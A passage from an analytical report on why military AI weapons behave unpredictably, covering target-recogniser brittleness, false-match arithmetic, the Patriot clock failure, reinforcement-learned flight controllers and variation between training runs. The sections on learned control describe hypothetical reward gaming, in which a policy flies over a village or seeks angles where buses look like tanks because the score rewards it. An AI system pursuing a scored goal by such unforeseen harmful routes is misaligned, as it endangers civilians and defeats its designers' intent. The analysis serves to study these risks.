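The order of the rows would be hard to guess from first principles. Changing the frequency band alters the radar signal itself but lowers the network's accuracy by under 8 points, while moving the same vehicles from sand to streets lowers it by nearly 80. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, use "brittleness" for the rapid decline in performance outside the training data, and note that changes a person would expect to be irrelevant can cause it. The move to streets is a relevant change, though. Liu and colleagues describe buildings that hide vehicles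 and trees whose echoes overlap with theirs, which would make recognition harder for any system. Even the networks that Shaya trained on the vehicle alone scored only 30.8 per cent in the new scenes, so the ground is far from the whole explanation.

A buyer could not have picked the best method for the streets by comparing ordinary test scores, either. The method that scored highest on the random split, at 96.4 per cent, scored 19.5 per cent in new scenery. The best method in new scenery scored 33.6 per cent there and 89.1 per cent on the random split.

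Some shifts become foreseeable once somebody has measured them. Shaya trained networks on images from various viewing angles, keeping the number of images constant, and found that accuracy depended mostly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent at a gap of 15 degrees, 39 per cent at 30 and 26 per cent at 45. Since a weapon's viewing angle is usually available to its software, designers could prevent it from matching at angles too far from those in the training set. No comparable scale exists for differences in scenery, such as those between a test range in Nevada and a village in Donbas.

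Infrared recognition has the same problem. Lenhard and colleagues studied drone detection with three public sets of thermal images and networks of several sizes from two generations of the YOLO family of object detectors. The choice of training data mattered more than using a newer or larger network, and training on one set and testing on another could work well while the reverse worked badly. Their best setup still missed more than 40 per cent of the drones. Misses were especially common when drones were very small, flew against cluttered city backgrounds, or were at nearly the same temperature as their background. An operator can use this information, as with the hypothetical infrared seeker that fails at dawn. But these errors are missed targets, which usually endanger civilians less than false matches do.

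By camouflaging a vehicle, soldiers can deliberately make it look different from the pictures a detector was trained on. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors trained on 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage did substantially worse on real photographs of vehicles under branches, nets or special paint-like coverings. Most of the vehicles were still clearly visible, and the main difficulty was naming their type. Using image generators to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures improved results by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, on a 100-point measure of how well a detector finds and names objects.

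That is a large improvement from generated images, but it depended on knowing in advance that branches and nets would appear. The gain for the special coverings, which the image generators had been trained on less, was only 4.4 points, even after the researchers had tuned a generator on real examples. A war will contain shifts that developers didn't think of and so didn't prepare the network for.

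### Small changes near the threshold

A network can also surprise people in conditions that match its tests. Suppose the munition's sensor captures a pickup truck in two consecutive frames, and the light changes slightly between them. The network scores the truck 0.78 in the first frame and 0.82 in the second. No person would notice any difference between the frames, but only the second score is high enough to count as a match.

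This can happen because the score depends on thousands of pixels at once. Changing one pixel by one brightness level will hardly ever matter. Equally small changes to several thousand pixels may cancel out, or may push the score in the same direction and add up. Kapusta and colleagues write that small changes in the input "may produce chaotic changes in output", and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee what a network will do. These claims are about modern networks in general, and are a weaker basis for judging target recognisers than the accuracy measurements above.

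Written rules have thresholds too. If the rule is "longer than six metres", a van measured at 5.99 metres is safe and one measured at 6.01 is not. But an engineer knows where that threshold is and can look up which vans are about six metres long. A network's threshold depends on all 16,384 pixel values together, and nobody has mapped it.

Designers can reduce the flickering by requiring a match in, say, five frames in a row. This helps when the errors come and go with the light, but not with the tractor on the mud, which would look like a tank in all five frames.

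### When the false-match rate is wrong

The radar studies measured how often a network named the right vehicle type when every test picture showed one of the listed types. The munition also has to reject everything that isn't a tank, and none of the studies' accuracy figures is a false-match rate. The studies show that accuracy can collapse in new conditions, but the munition's operator can't use them to work out how many civilian cars it would attack in those conditions.

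Suppose, then, that the false-match rate in the field is 3 per cent, and not the 0.5 per cent that the testers measured. The chance that at least one of the 200 civilian vehicles would match is now

1 − 0.97^200 ≈ 0.998.

At the tested false-match rate, an average of one civilian vehicle in the box would match, and the chance of at least one match was 63 per cent. At the new rate, the average rises to six. If the munition still recognises nine tanks in ten, the chance that it strikes a civilian vehicle rises from about 19 per cent to about 60. The operator sees the same box with the same traffic and has no reason to expect a change.

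This uncertainty behaves differently from the earlier kind. If a commander launches ten munitions with copies of the same network over ten such boxes, and the tested rate holds, about two will strike civilian vehicles, and the commander can plan on roughly that number. If the true rate is 3 per cent, about six will. If the commander thinks the two rates are equally likely, the average forecast is four, but four is not a very likely result. All ten munitions share whatever is wrong with the network, so launching more of them does not average it out. The commander knows neither which vehicle a weapon will hit nor which odds apply. How far testing can narrow the range of possible rates is a separate and difficult statistical question.

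### The clock in the Patriot

A programmer might object that none of this is special to neural networks, since software written by hand often surprises people too. The usual example is from the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

The US General Accounting Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock. The software counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, just as one third does in decimal, and the computer cut them off to fit its memory. The stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. After the battery had been running for 100 hours, the count had reached 3.6 million, and

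3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The radar searched the wrong part of the sky for it, and the battery never fired.

The software was deterministic, written by people, and open to inspection by the army that used it, yet it failed in a way that the crew did not expect. The ICRC notes other failures, in which air-defence systems shot down friendly aircraft before their operators could intervene. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) add in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* that fixed rules, like learned models, may fail in new situations, for instance because somebody specified the rules badly. Software is therefore not predictable merely because people wrote its rules.

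The Patriot's error was much easier to foresee, though. Anyone who had read the relevant part of its program could have done the multiplication above and worked out the error after 8, 20 or 100 hours without firing a missile. Israeli users had noticed the drift and reported it about two weeks earlier. Programmers had already corrected the software, but the new version reached Dhahran the day after the attack. The dangerous condition, a long running time, was simple to state, and a short instruction to restart the system every few hours would have protected the barracks in the meantime.

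Suppose the example munition has struck a bus, and transmitted its last picture before it hit. Because the network is deterministic, the engineers can run the picture through their own copy and get the same wrong score. They can also cover parts of the picture one at a time, and may find that the score drops when they hide the luggage on the roof. That partly explains the error with this bus, but they still wouldn't know whether a van with a ladder, or the same bus in rain, would also match. They would have to find pictures of those and try them. If they retrain the network with more buses, they will have a different network, which needs testing again.

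They could not have worked out the mistake from the parameters before the launch, whereas somebody could have worked out the clock error in advance. At best, they could have tested the network on pictures of buses with luggage, if that had occurred to them. Popular Science points out that soldiers can watch for an error that testing has revealed, but if the error never appeared in testing, they have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

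Even in conventional software, people can miss faults that they could have found. Engineers could have calculated the Patriot's error for years, but 28 people died because of it before the correction arrived. Large military programs are too long for anyone to check every line by hand, so the practical difference from a neural network is smaller. There is still a difference, because engineers who suspect a particular fault can settle the matter by checking the relevant code.

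### Fewer errors that are harder to avoid

Supporters of learned recognition have a stronger argument than the one about ordinary software. They can say that what matters is how many mistakes a weapon makes, and that a network may make far fewer. The general claim is plausible. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who are mostly concerned with the harm such systems can do, accept that the systems can surpass human performance with enough data. Radar researchers have largely moved from hand-designed features to learned ones, and scores on familiar data are very high. It may be impossible to write a usable rule for recognizing a tank on a busy road.

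Whether fewer errors are better depends partly on whether the operator can avoid the errors that remain. Suppose another version of the example munition uses a written rule, based on heat and length, and also recognises nine tanks in ten. The rule mistakes every long-distance bus for a tank, but no other civilian vehicle. Four of the 200 civilian vehicles are long-distance buses, so its false-match rate is 2 per cent. The munition with the network has a false-match rate of 0.5 per cent, but its errors are scattered over vehicles with nothing obvious in common.

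If the operators launch without further thought, the rule strikes a civilian vehicle about 53 per cent of the time and the network 19 per cent, so the network is much safer. But the rule's operator can ask the engineers what the rule gets wrong and keep the munition away from the bus route. If that excludes all four buses, the risk from the rule falls to zero. The network's operator has no similar precaution to take.

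This example makes the rule look better than it would in practice, since a real rule would seldom fail in such a clear-cut way, and the bus route might be the road the tanks are on. It also assumes that the network's 0.5 per cent error rate holds in the field. If it does, and the buses are everywhere, an army that cares about civilians should choose the network and accept that its mistakes will be harder to explain. If the rate is really 3 per cent, the network strikes a civilian vehicle 60 per cent of the time and does worse than even the careless use of the rule. The case for learned recognition is therefore strongest where somebody has measured its error rate on the same kind of ground, in the same season and from the same height. Armies can often arrange that for a strait or a border they have watched for years, but can hardly do so for a town they have never seen from the air.

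## Learned control policies: a known goal reached by unforeseen actions

So far, the only learned part of the example munition has been its recogniser. Other software flies the munition, deciding when to turn, how low to go and which vehicle to approach next. Engineers can write the rules for this by hand, or a computer can learn them by trial and error in a simulator, a method several developers of fighter-aircraft software now use. The designers of a learned controller specify which results count as good but not which actions to take, so they can know exactly what goal they set without knowing how the weapon will reach it.

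### Learning from a score

Engineers call this kind of trial and error reinforcement learning. At each moment, the program receives the state, a description of the situation. For the munition, this might include its position, height and speed, and the vehicles it has found so far. The program picks an action, such as turning left or starting a dive. The simulator computes what happens next, then returns the new state and a number called the reward, perhaps 100 for hitting a tank and 0 for anything else. The cycle repeats until the flight ends, and then another begins.

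The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network that takes in the state and gives a probability for each possible action. At first the munition flies more or less at random. After each batch of flights, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that led to better totals than usual more likely and the others less likely. When the totals stop improving, the developers can freeze the network.

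The flight controller is never told the right action in any state, whereas a recogniser's training pictures come with the right answers, so the controller needs a great deal of practice. *Saab, Helsing let Gripen fighter fly with AI in charge* (Sprenger, 2025) describes how the German company Helsing trained an AI pilot called Centaur by having it compete against itself in a simulator of the Swedish Gripen fighter. Helsing counts this training as equivalent to 50 years of human pilot experience.

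### What the objective leaves open

Training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …].

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E stands for the average over everything that varies between flights, such as the wind and the position of the tank. Actions do not appear in the formula and affect the total only through the rewards that follow, so two flights with the same rewards at the same times are equally good, whatever else happened in them.

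Suppose a step lasts one minute, γ is 0.95, and the munition earns 100 for hitting a tank. It can reach the tank in ten minutes by flying over open fields or around a wood, or in eight by flying low over a village. The table shows what each route earns, and what happens if the designers subtract a penalty in the fourth minute for crossing the village.

| Route | Calculation | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
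| Over the fields | 100 × 0.95^10 | 59.9 |
| Around the wood | 100 × 0.95^10 | 59.9 |
| Over the village, no penalty | 100 × 0.95^8 | 66.3 |
| Over the village, penalty of 5 | 100 × 0.95^8 − 5 × 0.95^4 | 62.3 |
| Over the village, penalty of 10 | 100 × 0.95^8 − 10 × 0.95^4 | 58.2 |

The objective doesn't favour the fields or the wood, so which one the munition uses may depend on an accident of training. Without a penalty, training favours the village, although nobody decided that the munition should fly there. A penalty of 5 doesn't change this, because the two minutes saved are worth more. To prevent it, the designers have to think of the village and set the penalty above about 8.

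### Predicting the win but not the moves

People can often predict that a strong chess player will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions a system smarter than any human will take to reach its goals, even if they know the goals. His proof is that anyone who could accurately predict the system's decisions could also make them, and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter. He says the same problem appears in narrower programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose developers knew that its goal was to win but not what it would play each turn.

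The proof doesn't cover any existing flight controller, since none is smarter than people in general. It also assumes that a person predicts without tools. Deep Blue's developers could not work out its next move in their heads, but they could have run a copy of the program on the same position. Similarly, engineers can run a copy of a frozen flight controller in a simulator, as long as they know which states the controller will encounter.

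In practice they don't know the states, and for a controller this problem grows during the flight. A munition with three options each second has 3^60 possible sequences of actions in a minute, or about 4 followed by 28 zeros. Each action also changes what the munition senses next. A gust that delays one turn by a second may bring a different vehicle into view, and the rest of the flight can then differ entirely from the simulated one.

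The observation about chess still holds for narrower systems, whose results can be predictable even when their moves are not. But predicting the result well requires a good record under the same conditions. Chess has the same rules in training and in use, whereas a controller trained in a simulator can meet different conditions in a real aircraft. When AI agents first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 used for research, the US military's research agency, DARPA (2023), reported no major issues but some differences from the simulated results. If a controller hits a tank on only 60 per cent of its flights, its operator can foresee neither the moves nor the outcome. Strange moves also do not prove that a system is skilled. Yampolskiy cites the possibility that a program less competent than a person could still surprise people, because it searches among options that humans handle badly.

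The prediction also covers only what the designers scored. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that AI agents consistently beat human pilots in simulations before the X-62A's dogfights, but those simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. The team added such rules before the live flights. Correctly predicting that the agents would win in the simulator did not show that the aircraft would survive the same manoeuvres.

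Scoring success wrongly could have worse results with the munition. If its designers gave the reward whenever the recogniser reported a tank, without checking that the vehicle was one, training would favour any approach that produced a high score, including a steep angle from which buses look like tanks. Careful designers can avoid this in a simulator, which has a record of which vehicles are tanks, but nobody has that record for a real search area.

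Yampolskiy adds that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state, and that the great majority are unsafe. Training does not pick paths at random, so the proportion matters little. The danger is that a harmful path scores at least as well as the harmless ones, as the village route did.

### A drone in a cave

Some unpredictability of this sort is the reason for using an autonomous system. Suppose an operator sends a drone into a cave to photograph the inside. He can't predict where the drone will turn, because he doesn't know where the passages lead. If he did, he could program the whole route and would have much less need for autonomy.

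A drone that followed a simple written rule, such as keeping the wall on its left, would be just as unpredictable to this operator, because the uncertainty comes from the cave. Learning makes a difference once somebody has a map. An engineer can then trace the rule-based drone's path with a pencil, but to find the path of a drone with a learned policy, she has to simulate the cave and run the policy in it.

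If the cave is empty, the drone's route hardly matters as long as it returns with the pictures. An operator who insisted on predicting each turn would make the drone much less useful without making it safer. The route does matter if people are sheltering in one of the passages and the drone carries explosives.

### Choices that change who is harmed

An action matters here if a different one would have changed anybody's chance of being hurt. The order in which a weapon examines vehicles often matters in this sense. The earlier calculation, which gave the example munition a 19 per cent chance of striking a civilian vehicle, assumed that it examined the 4 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles in random order. A learned policy would not search at random. Suppose the civilian vehicles are on the roads and the tanks are in the fields.

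If the policy searches the roads first, the munition examines all 200 civilian vehicles before it reaches a tank. The chance that it strikes one of them is the full 63 per cent. If the policy searches the fields first, the munition reaches the civilian vehicles only after failing to recognise all four tanks, which has a probability of 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. The chance of a civilian strike is then

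0.0001 × 0.63 ≈ 0.00006,

or about 1 in 16,000. The recogniser, the search area and the goal are the same in both cases. The policy's habit might come from something as incidental as where the simulator's programmers had placed the tanks.

Height can also matter, because it affects the angle from which the camera sees a vehicle. In Shaya's radar experiments, accuracy dropped as the viewing angle moved further from those in the training images. A controller that learns to approach more steeply may save a few seconds, but may also bring the recogniser to an angle at which nobody measured its false-match rate. Testing the controller and recogniser separately would not reveal this problem.

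Other choices matter because weapons fail or miss. If one munition in fifty loses power in flight, its route determines whether it falls on a field or a playground. For a drone that drops bombs, the release point and the direction of approach matter for the same reason. Suppose the target is in a street and the bombs tend to land a little beyond it. Bombs that miss will land in the street if the drone approaches along it, but on the houses if the drone approaches across it. Both approaches earn the same reward if the simulator counts only hits on the target.

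### Dogfights and what came after

A well-known military example is DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament held in August 2020. Companies had spent about a year building AI agents to fly simulated F-16s in close combat, using only nose guns. According to *AI Versus Ace*, the rules did not let the agents learn during the tournament. Heron Systems' agent, trained by reinforcement learning, reached the final against a US Air Force F-16 instructor code-named Banger and won all five matches. It reacted faster than he did, but it also used unconventional tactics, flying extremely close to him and shooting from unusual angles.

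Five simulated fights are weak evidence of how such an agent would perform in a war, but better evidence about its tactics. Everyone understood that the goal was to hit the opponent, yet a program with fixed parameters pursued it by flying in ways that trained pilots normally don't. A very close pass endangers nobody in a simulator, but the choice of how close to fly matters when there are people in the aircraft.

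AI agents have since flown real fighters, including the X-62A, which fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. One agent, Centaur, flew a Gripen E three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the third flight was against a crewed Gripen D, beyond visual range. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and direction, and in some runs cut off data from command and control. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and told the pilot when to fire simulated missiles. Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and Saab's chief innovation officer, said afterwards that it was "not a given" that a human pilot would win against such an opponent.

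That comment is about the agent's strength, and neither TWZ nor Sprenger describes a tactic that the pilots failed to foresee. GovCon Exec repeats a claim from Helsing's website that Centaur is capable of "creative decision-making", but gives no example. The companies may have seen surprising manoeuvres and kept them secret, or the agent may have flown much as a good pilot would. The public record of these flights is therefore evidence that learned controllers can fly fighters in set scenarios, but it contains little about how often they surprise their developers.

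More such flights have followed. In a 2025 project called Have Remy, an AI agent flew missile-evasion manoeuvres on an F-16 with two people aboard, one of whom told Aerospace America that the flight was "extremely nauseating". Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) says the agent's training took hours and included billions of simulated missions. In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A used a real infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. By July, DARPA (2026) was reporting human-supervised, AI-controlled flights of an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet. Saab has also flown AI agents, which it trains in simulation to meet defined objectives, according to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*. As the missing airframe rule showed,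 the value of an agent's success depends largely on the quality of those objectives.

### Limits that do not depend on the policy

Designers can rule out some of a controller's actions without predicting what it will do. The simplest method is to clamp a command, which means capping it at a fixed limit. If the limit is 4 g, or four times the force of gravity, and the controller commands 7 g, the aircraft receives a command for 4 g. This limit applies on every flight. Unlike the penalty for crossing the village, the clamp can't be outweighed by a larger reward elsewhere.

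Clamping works less well for limits on position. A jet 2 kilometres from a forbidden area may be perfectly safe if it is flying parallel to the boundary, but heading straight for it at 200 metres a second, it may already be too late to turn. The radius of a level turn is

R = V² / (g tan φ),

where V is the speed, g is 9.8 metres per second squared and φ is the bank angle. At 200 metres a second and a bank of 60 degrees, R is about 2.4 kilometres. The software therefore has to consider whether the aircraft could still get away, as well as how far it is from the line.

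Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system that does this on the X-62A. It has a simple backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees. During the flight, a computer keeps simulating what would happen if the aircraft began that turn immediately, and finds the smallest margin to any limit along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

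command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the margin, and β is a setting that determines how early the backup intervenes. With a large margin, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. When the margin reaches 0, λ is 1 and the backup flies alone.

Suppose β is 0.5, the pilot commands a roll of 20 degrees a second towards the boundary, and the backup commands a roll at the same rate away from it. At a margin of 6, λ is 0.05 and the aircraft still rolls towards the boundary at 18 degrees a second. At a margin of 1, λ is 0.61 and the aircraft rolls away at about 4 degrees a second.

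Over five flights in September 2024, the system completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. It kept the aircraft out of the forbidden airspace and, in the altitude test, between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The measured force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. The aircraft also bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because control kept shifting between him and the backup.

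In these flights, the software supervised a human pilot, not an AI agent. The result should carry over to AI agents to some extent, because the formula doesn't depend on the source of the command, and a pilot who is trying to break the rules is a demanding test. But 14 test points are few, and the first author heads a company that develops this kind of software. The mathematical guarantee also applies only to a simplified aircraft, modeled as a point mass in still air.

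Safety pilots aboard the X-62A were a further safeguard in its 2023 dogfights. Edwards Air Force Base reports that they could switch off the AI independently but never had to. An expendable munition has no one aboard to do this. Even a crew with a backup system still has to pay attention. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), Colonel James Valpiani of the Air Force's test pilot school noted that pilots still have to keep track of the terrain when their fighter has a system that automatically pulls it up before it hits the ground.

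### What remains inside the limits

A boundary around the example munition's 20 square kilometres would keep it out of the next district, and a minimum height before the final dive would prevent a low pass over the village. Neither limit would affect the order in which it examines the 204 vehicles, which determined whether the risk was 63 per cent or almost none. Designers could also forbid it to search the roads, but only if they knew the civilians would be there.

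Limits can change the rest of the flight, too. If the designers trained the policy without a minimum height, it may keep commanding a descent that the limit blocks. The munition could stay at the minimum height for its full 30 minutes and never find a tank, or drift into states that its training didn't cover. Training with the limits in place reduces this problem, but the designers then have to test the policy and the limits as one system.

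A clamp or a backup controller also needs a margin that the software can calculate. Height, position and acceleration are suitable because the munition can measure them fairly well. But the software would need another recogniser to estimate the number of people near a vehicle. That recogniser would make its own mistakes, and the backup would turn the munition away only if the recogniser detected somebody.

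Finally, the backup works only if a safe manoeuvre is still possible. A fighter can nearly always turn away from a line on a map, but a diving munition is soon too low to pull out. If it starts at 300 metres, dives at 60 metres a second and needs 100 metres to pull out, it has a little over three seconds in which to abort. The backup cannot help someone who walks out of a doorway in the last second and a half before impact.

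## How behaviour changes between training runs, retraining and software updates

The example munition's recogniser and its flight controller each come from one training run. If the developers repeated a run with the same pictures and settings, they would usually get a network that scored similarly on tests but made somewhat different mistakes. They also get a different network whenever they retrain for an update. So operators who have spent months learning one version's faults can't assume that the next version has the same ones.

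### Where chance enters training

Before training starts, a computer fills the network with small random parameters. The values must differ because parts of a layer that start out identical would receive identical adjustments and never learn to detect different things. The training program then shuffles the pictures, so each run uses them in a different order. A flight controller also learns by trying random actions, and its early actions affect which situations it practises in.

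A random-number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Developers who fix the seed, the software and the order of the arithmetic can repeat a training run exactly. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found no variation between such runs. When runs did vary, it could not establish whether the initial parameters or the early experience mattered more.

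Fixing only one source of randomness in training can leave most of the variation between runs in place. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results for small language models trained five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final error measure was 0.0082 when both the initial parameters and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Either source alone produced nearly the full spread, probably because each adjustment in training depends on the mistakes that remain after earlier adjustments.

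Fixing the random seed makes a training run repeatable but doesn't ensure that the resulting network is good. Developers who always use seed 1 still don't know how well their network would perform over snow compared with networks trained from seeds 2 to 50.

### Equal test scores, different rules

A very small recogniser shows how chance can decide what a network learns. Suppose it has two cues, a tank-shaped outline (a) and churned mud (b), each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its score is

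w₁a + w₂b,

and training sets the weights w₁ and w₂. In the training pictures, every tank has both cues and no other vehicle has either. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore give every tank a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0. The weights could be 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, or a half each, and a test on similar pictures would give all three recognisers full marks.

A tank on a tarmac road has the outline but no mud. The first recogniser, which relies on the outline, gives it a score of 1. The second, which relies on mud, gives it 0, and the third, which weighs both equally, gives it 0.5. At a threshold of 0.8, only the first reports a match. A weapon using the second recogniser would also attack a muddy tractor. Nothing in the training pictures favours one set of weights over the others, so the random seed may determine which set training produces.

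D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data. They distinguish this from training data in which the wrong cue works better than the right one. If mud had separated the training pictures better than the outline did, the networks from every run would have relied on mud and failed in the same way. When the procedure is underspecified, training may produce a good network, but the developers can't count on it.

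To measure the effect, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the public ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, all starting from one network already trained on 300 million pictures. They tested every copy on ordinary photographs, on artificially damaged ones, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

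| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Scores for copies of ResNet-50 trained with different seeds varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures was of little use in predicting its score on pixelated ones. Still, pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, far more than the difference between a lucky seed and an unlucky one, so a buyer has more reason to worry about the conditions than about the seed.

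Networks with similar average scores can also make different mistakes. The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly equal scores on ObjectNet, but two of them gave different answers for 51 per cent of the pictures, compared with 25 per cent for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Part of the increase is unavoidable, because two networks that are both wrong can choose different wrong labels. This can't happen with yes-or-no recognisers, which have only one possible wrong answer for each picture.

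A second experiment by D'Amour and colleagues is closer to a change of sensor on a weapon. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Their results varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, but the new set had only 287 pictures.

Later work has found larger gaps. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six versions of a speech recogniser that differed only in their random seed had error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other on recordings like their training data, but up to 8.57 points apart on a different collection. None of the six had trained badly by the usual measure, so their developers would have had no reason to reject any of them.

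Training many networks and keeping the one with the best score does not solve this. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Jordan in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better on average on a second. Developers would have to compare the networks in the new conditions, which they can do only if they know those conditions in advance.

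### Controllers that learned different habits

Chance matters at least as much for learned controllers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated two-legged animal to run ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. A standard test put the probability of such a large gap arising by chance below 2 in 1,000 (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016), so a reader might have concluded that the groups came from different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits produce larger gaps than others, so the result shows how misleading a few runs can be but doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

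Controllers with similar rewards can also act differently. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce this. During training, a controller of the kind they study estimates the total reward Q that each action will lead to, then picks actions with probabilities proportional to

e^(Q/α),

where α, called the temperature, sets how much randomness there is. In the earlier example, the munition earned 59.9 whether it flew over the fields or around the wood. Suppose one training run estimates 60 for the fields and 59 for the wood, and another run makes the opposite error. At a temperature of 0.1, the first controller almost always chooses the fields and the second almost always chooses the wood. At a temperature of 5, they choose the fields 55 and 45 per cent of the time, so neither has yet settled into a habit based on a small error.

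Hussing and colleagues raise the temperature where two estimates within a single run disagree, and lower it as the estimates converge. Over 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude and the variance in reward by around half, but slowed learning somewhat. However, a high temperature makes runs more alike by making each one more random. If much of that randomness remained in a finished weapon, its developers could better predict how likely it was to take each route, but would be less able to predict which route it would take on a given flight.

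Some learned habits cause failures only on real hardware. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robot controllers that learned to put a peg in a hole. With some random seeds, the robot learned to turn the peg around by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in the simulator but needed timing that a real gripper often lacked. The researchers trained several controllers, added random errors to their actions in simulation, and kept the one that still succeeded most often. Success rates in this test matched real performance well. The test is a sensible precaution for any developer, but it worked because the researchers had correctly guessed how reality would differ from the simulator.

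Results from real trials are still noisy. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares two robot-arm controllers that learned from the same demonstrations. Both usually missed a ball with their first grasp, but one recovered and reached it in 7 of 10 attempts, the other in 2 of 20. These are few attempts, and the same controller's score also varies from one test to the next.

### How far two good recognisers can disagree

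For a yes-or-no recogniser, simple arithmetic limits how different two versions can be. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates, and let b be the share of pictures that both get wrong. With only two possible answers, the versions disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so

disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

Two versions with error rates e₁ and e₂ disagree on e₁ + e₂ of the pictures if they never make the same mistake. They disagree on |e₁ − e₂| if the worse version makes all of the better version's mistakes too. If we know only that two recognisers are each 95 per cent accurate, they could therefore disagree on anything from 0 to 10 per cent of pictures.

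Separately trained networks share many of their mistakes. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of the image network ResNet-152 that started from different initial parameters. Each was right on 78.3 per cent of the pictures, and on 10.4 per cent one was right and the other wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated, that second figure would have been 34 per cent.

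An operator's experience with one version is therefore evidence about the next, but weaker evidence than it was about the first. Suppose a depot holds 200 civilian vehicles, and version 1 of a munition has flown over them so often, in every kind of light, that its operators are sure it ignores them all. Version 2 then replaces it, with the same false-match rate of 0.5 per cent. If version 2 makes only mistakes that version 1 also made, it will ignore all the vehicles too. If the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, experience with version 1 is no evidence about how version 2 will treat these vehicles, and there is a 63 per cent chance that version 2 will mistake at least one of them for a tank.

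The truth probably lies in between. When Yan and colleagues retrained an image network without special precautions, it newly got wrong about 30 per cent as many pictures as it would have if the mistakes had been unrelated. At that ratio, each vehicle in the depot has a 0.15 per cent chance of becoming a false match, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9985^200 ≈ 0.26.

The ratio comes from everyday photographs sorted into a thousand categories, and it could be quite different for aerial images of tanks. But a crew that had seen version 1 ignore the depot a hundred times probably wouldn't guess a risk close to one in four.

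### Better on average, worse in places

Software engineers call it a "regression" when something that worked before an update fails after it. Yan and colleagues use "negative flip" for a picture that the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. In their retraining experiment, the overall error rate rose only from 30.24 to 30.29 per cent, but 6.44 per cent of all pictures were negative flips, or about one in eleven of those the old network had classified correctly.

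Even a large improvement can introduce new errors. Replacing AlexNet, a much older network, with ResNet-152 greatly reduced the error rate, but about 3 per cent of the pictures went from being classified correctly to being classified incorrectly. Similarly, an updated weapon could be safer overall but endanger people whom the old version would have left alone.

Developers can reduce negative flips by penalising the new network during training when its output differs from the old network's, with an extra penalty on pictures that the old one got right. This cut the rate from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent. A proportional reduction would lower the risk in the depot from 26 per cent to about 10. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut the rate further, to 1.70 per cent, but required about 16 times as many parameters, which could be too many for a small munition's computer.

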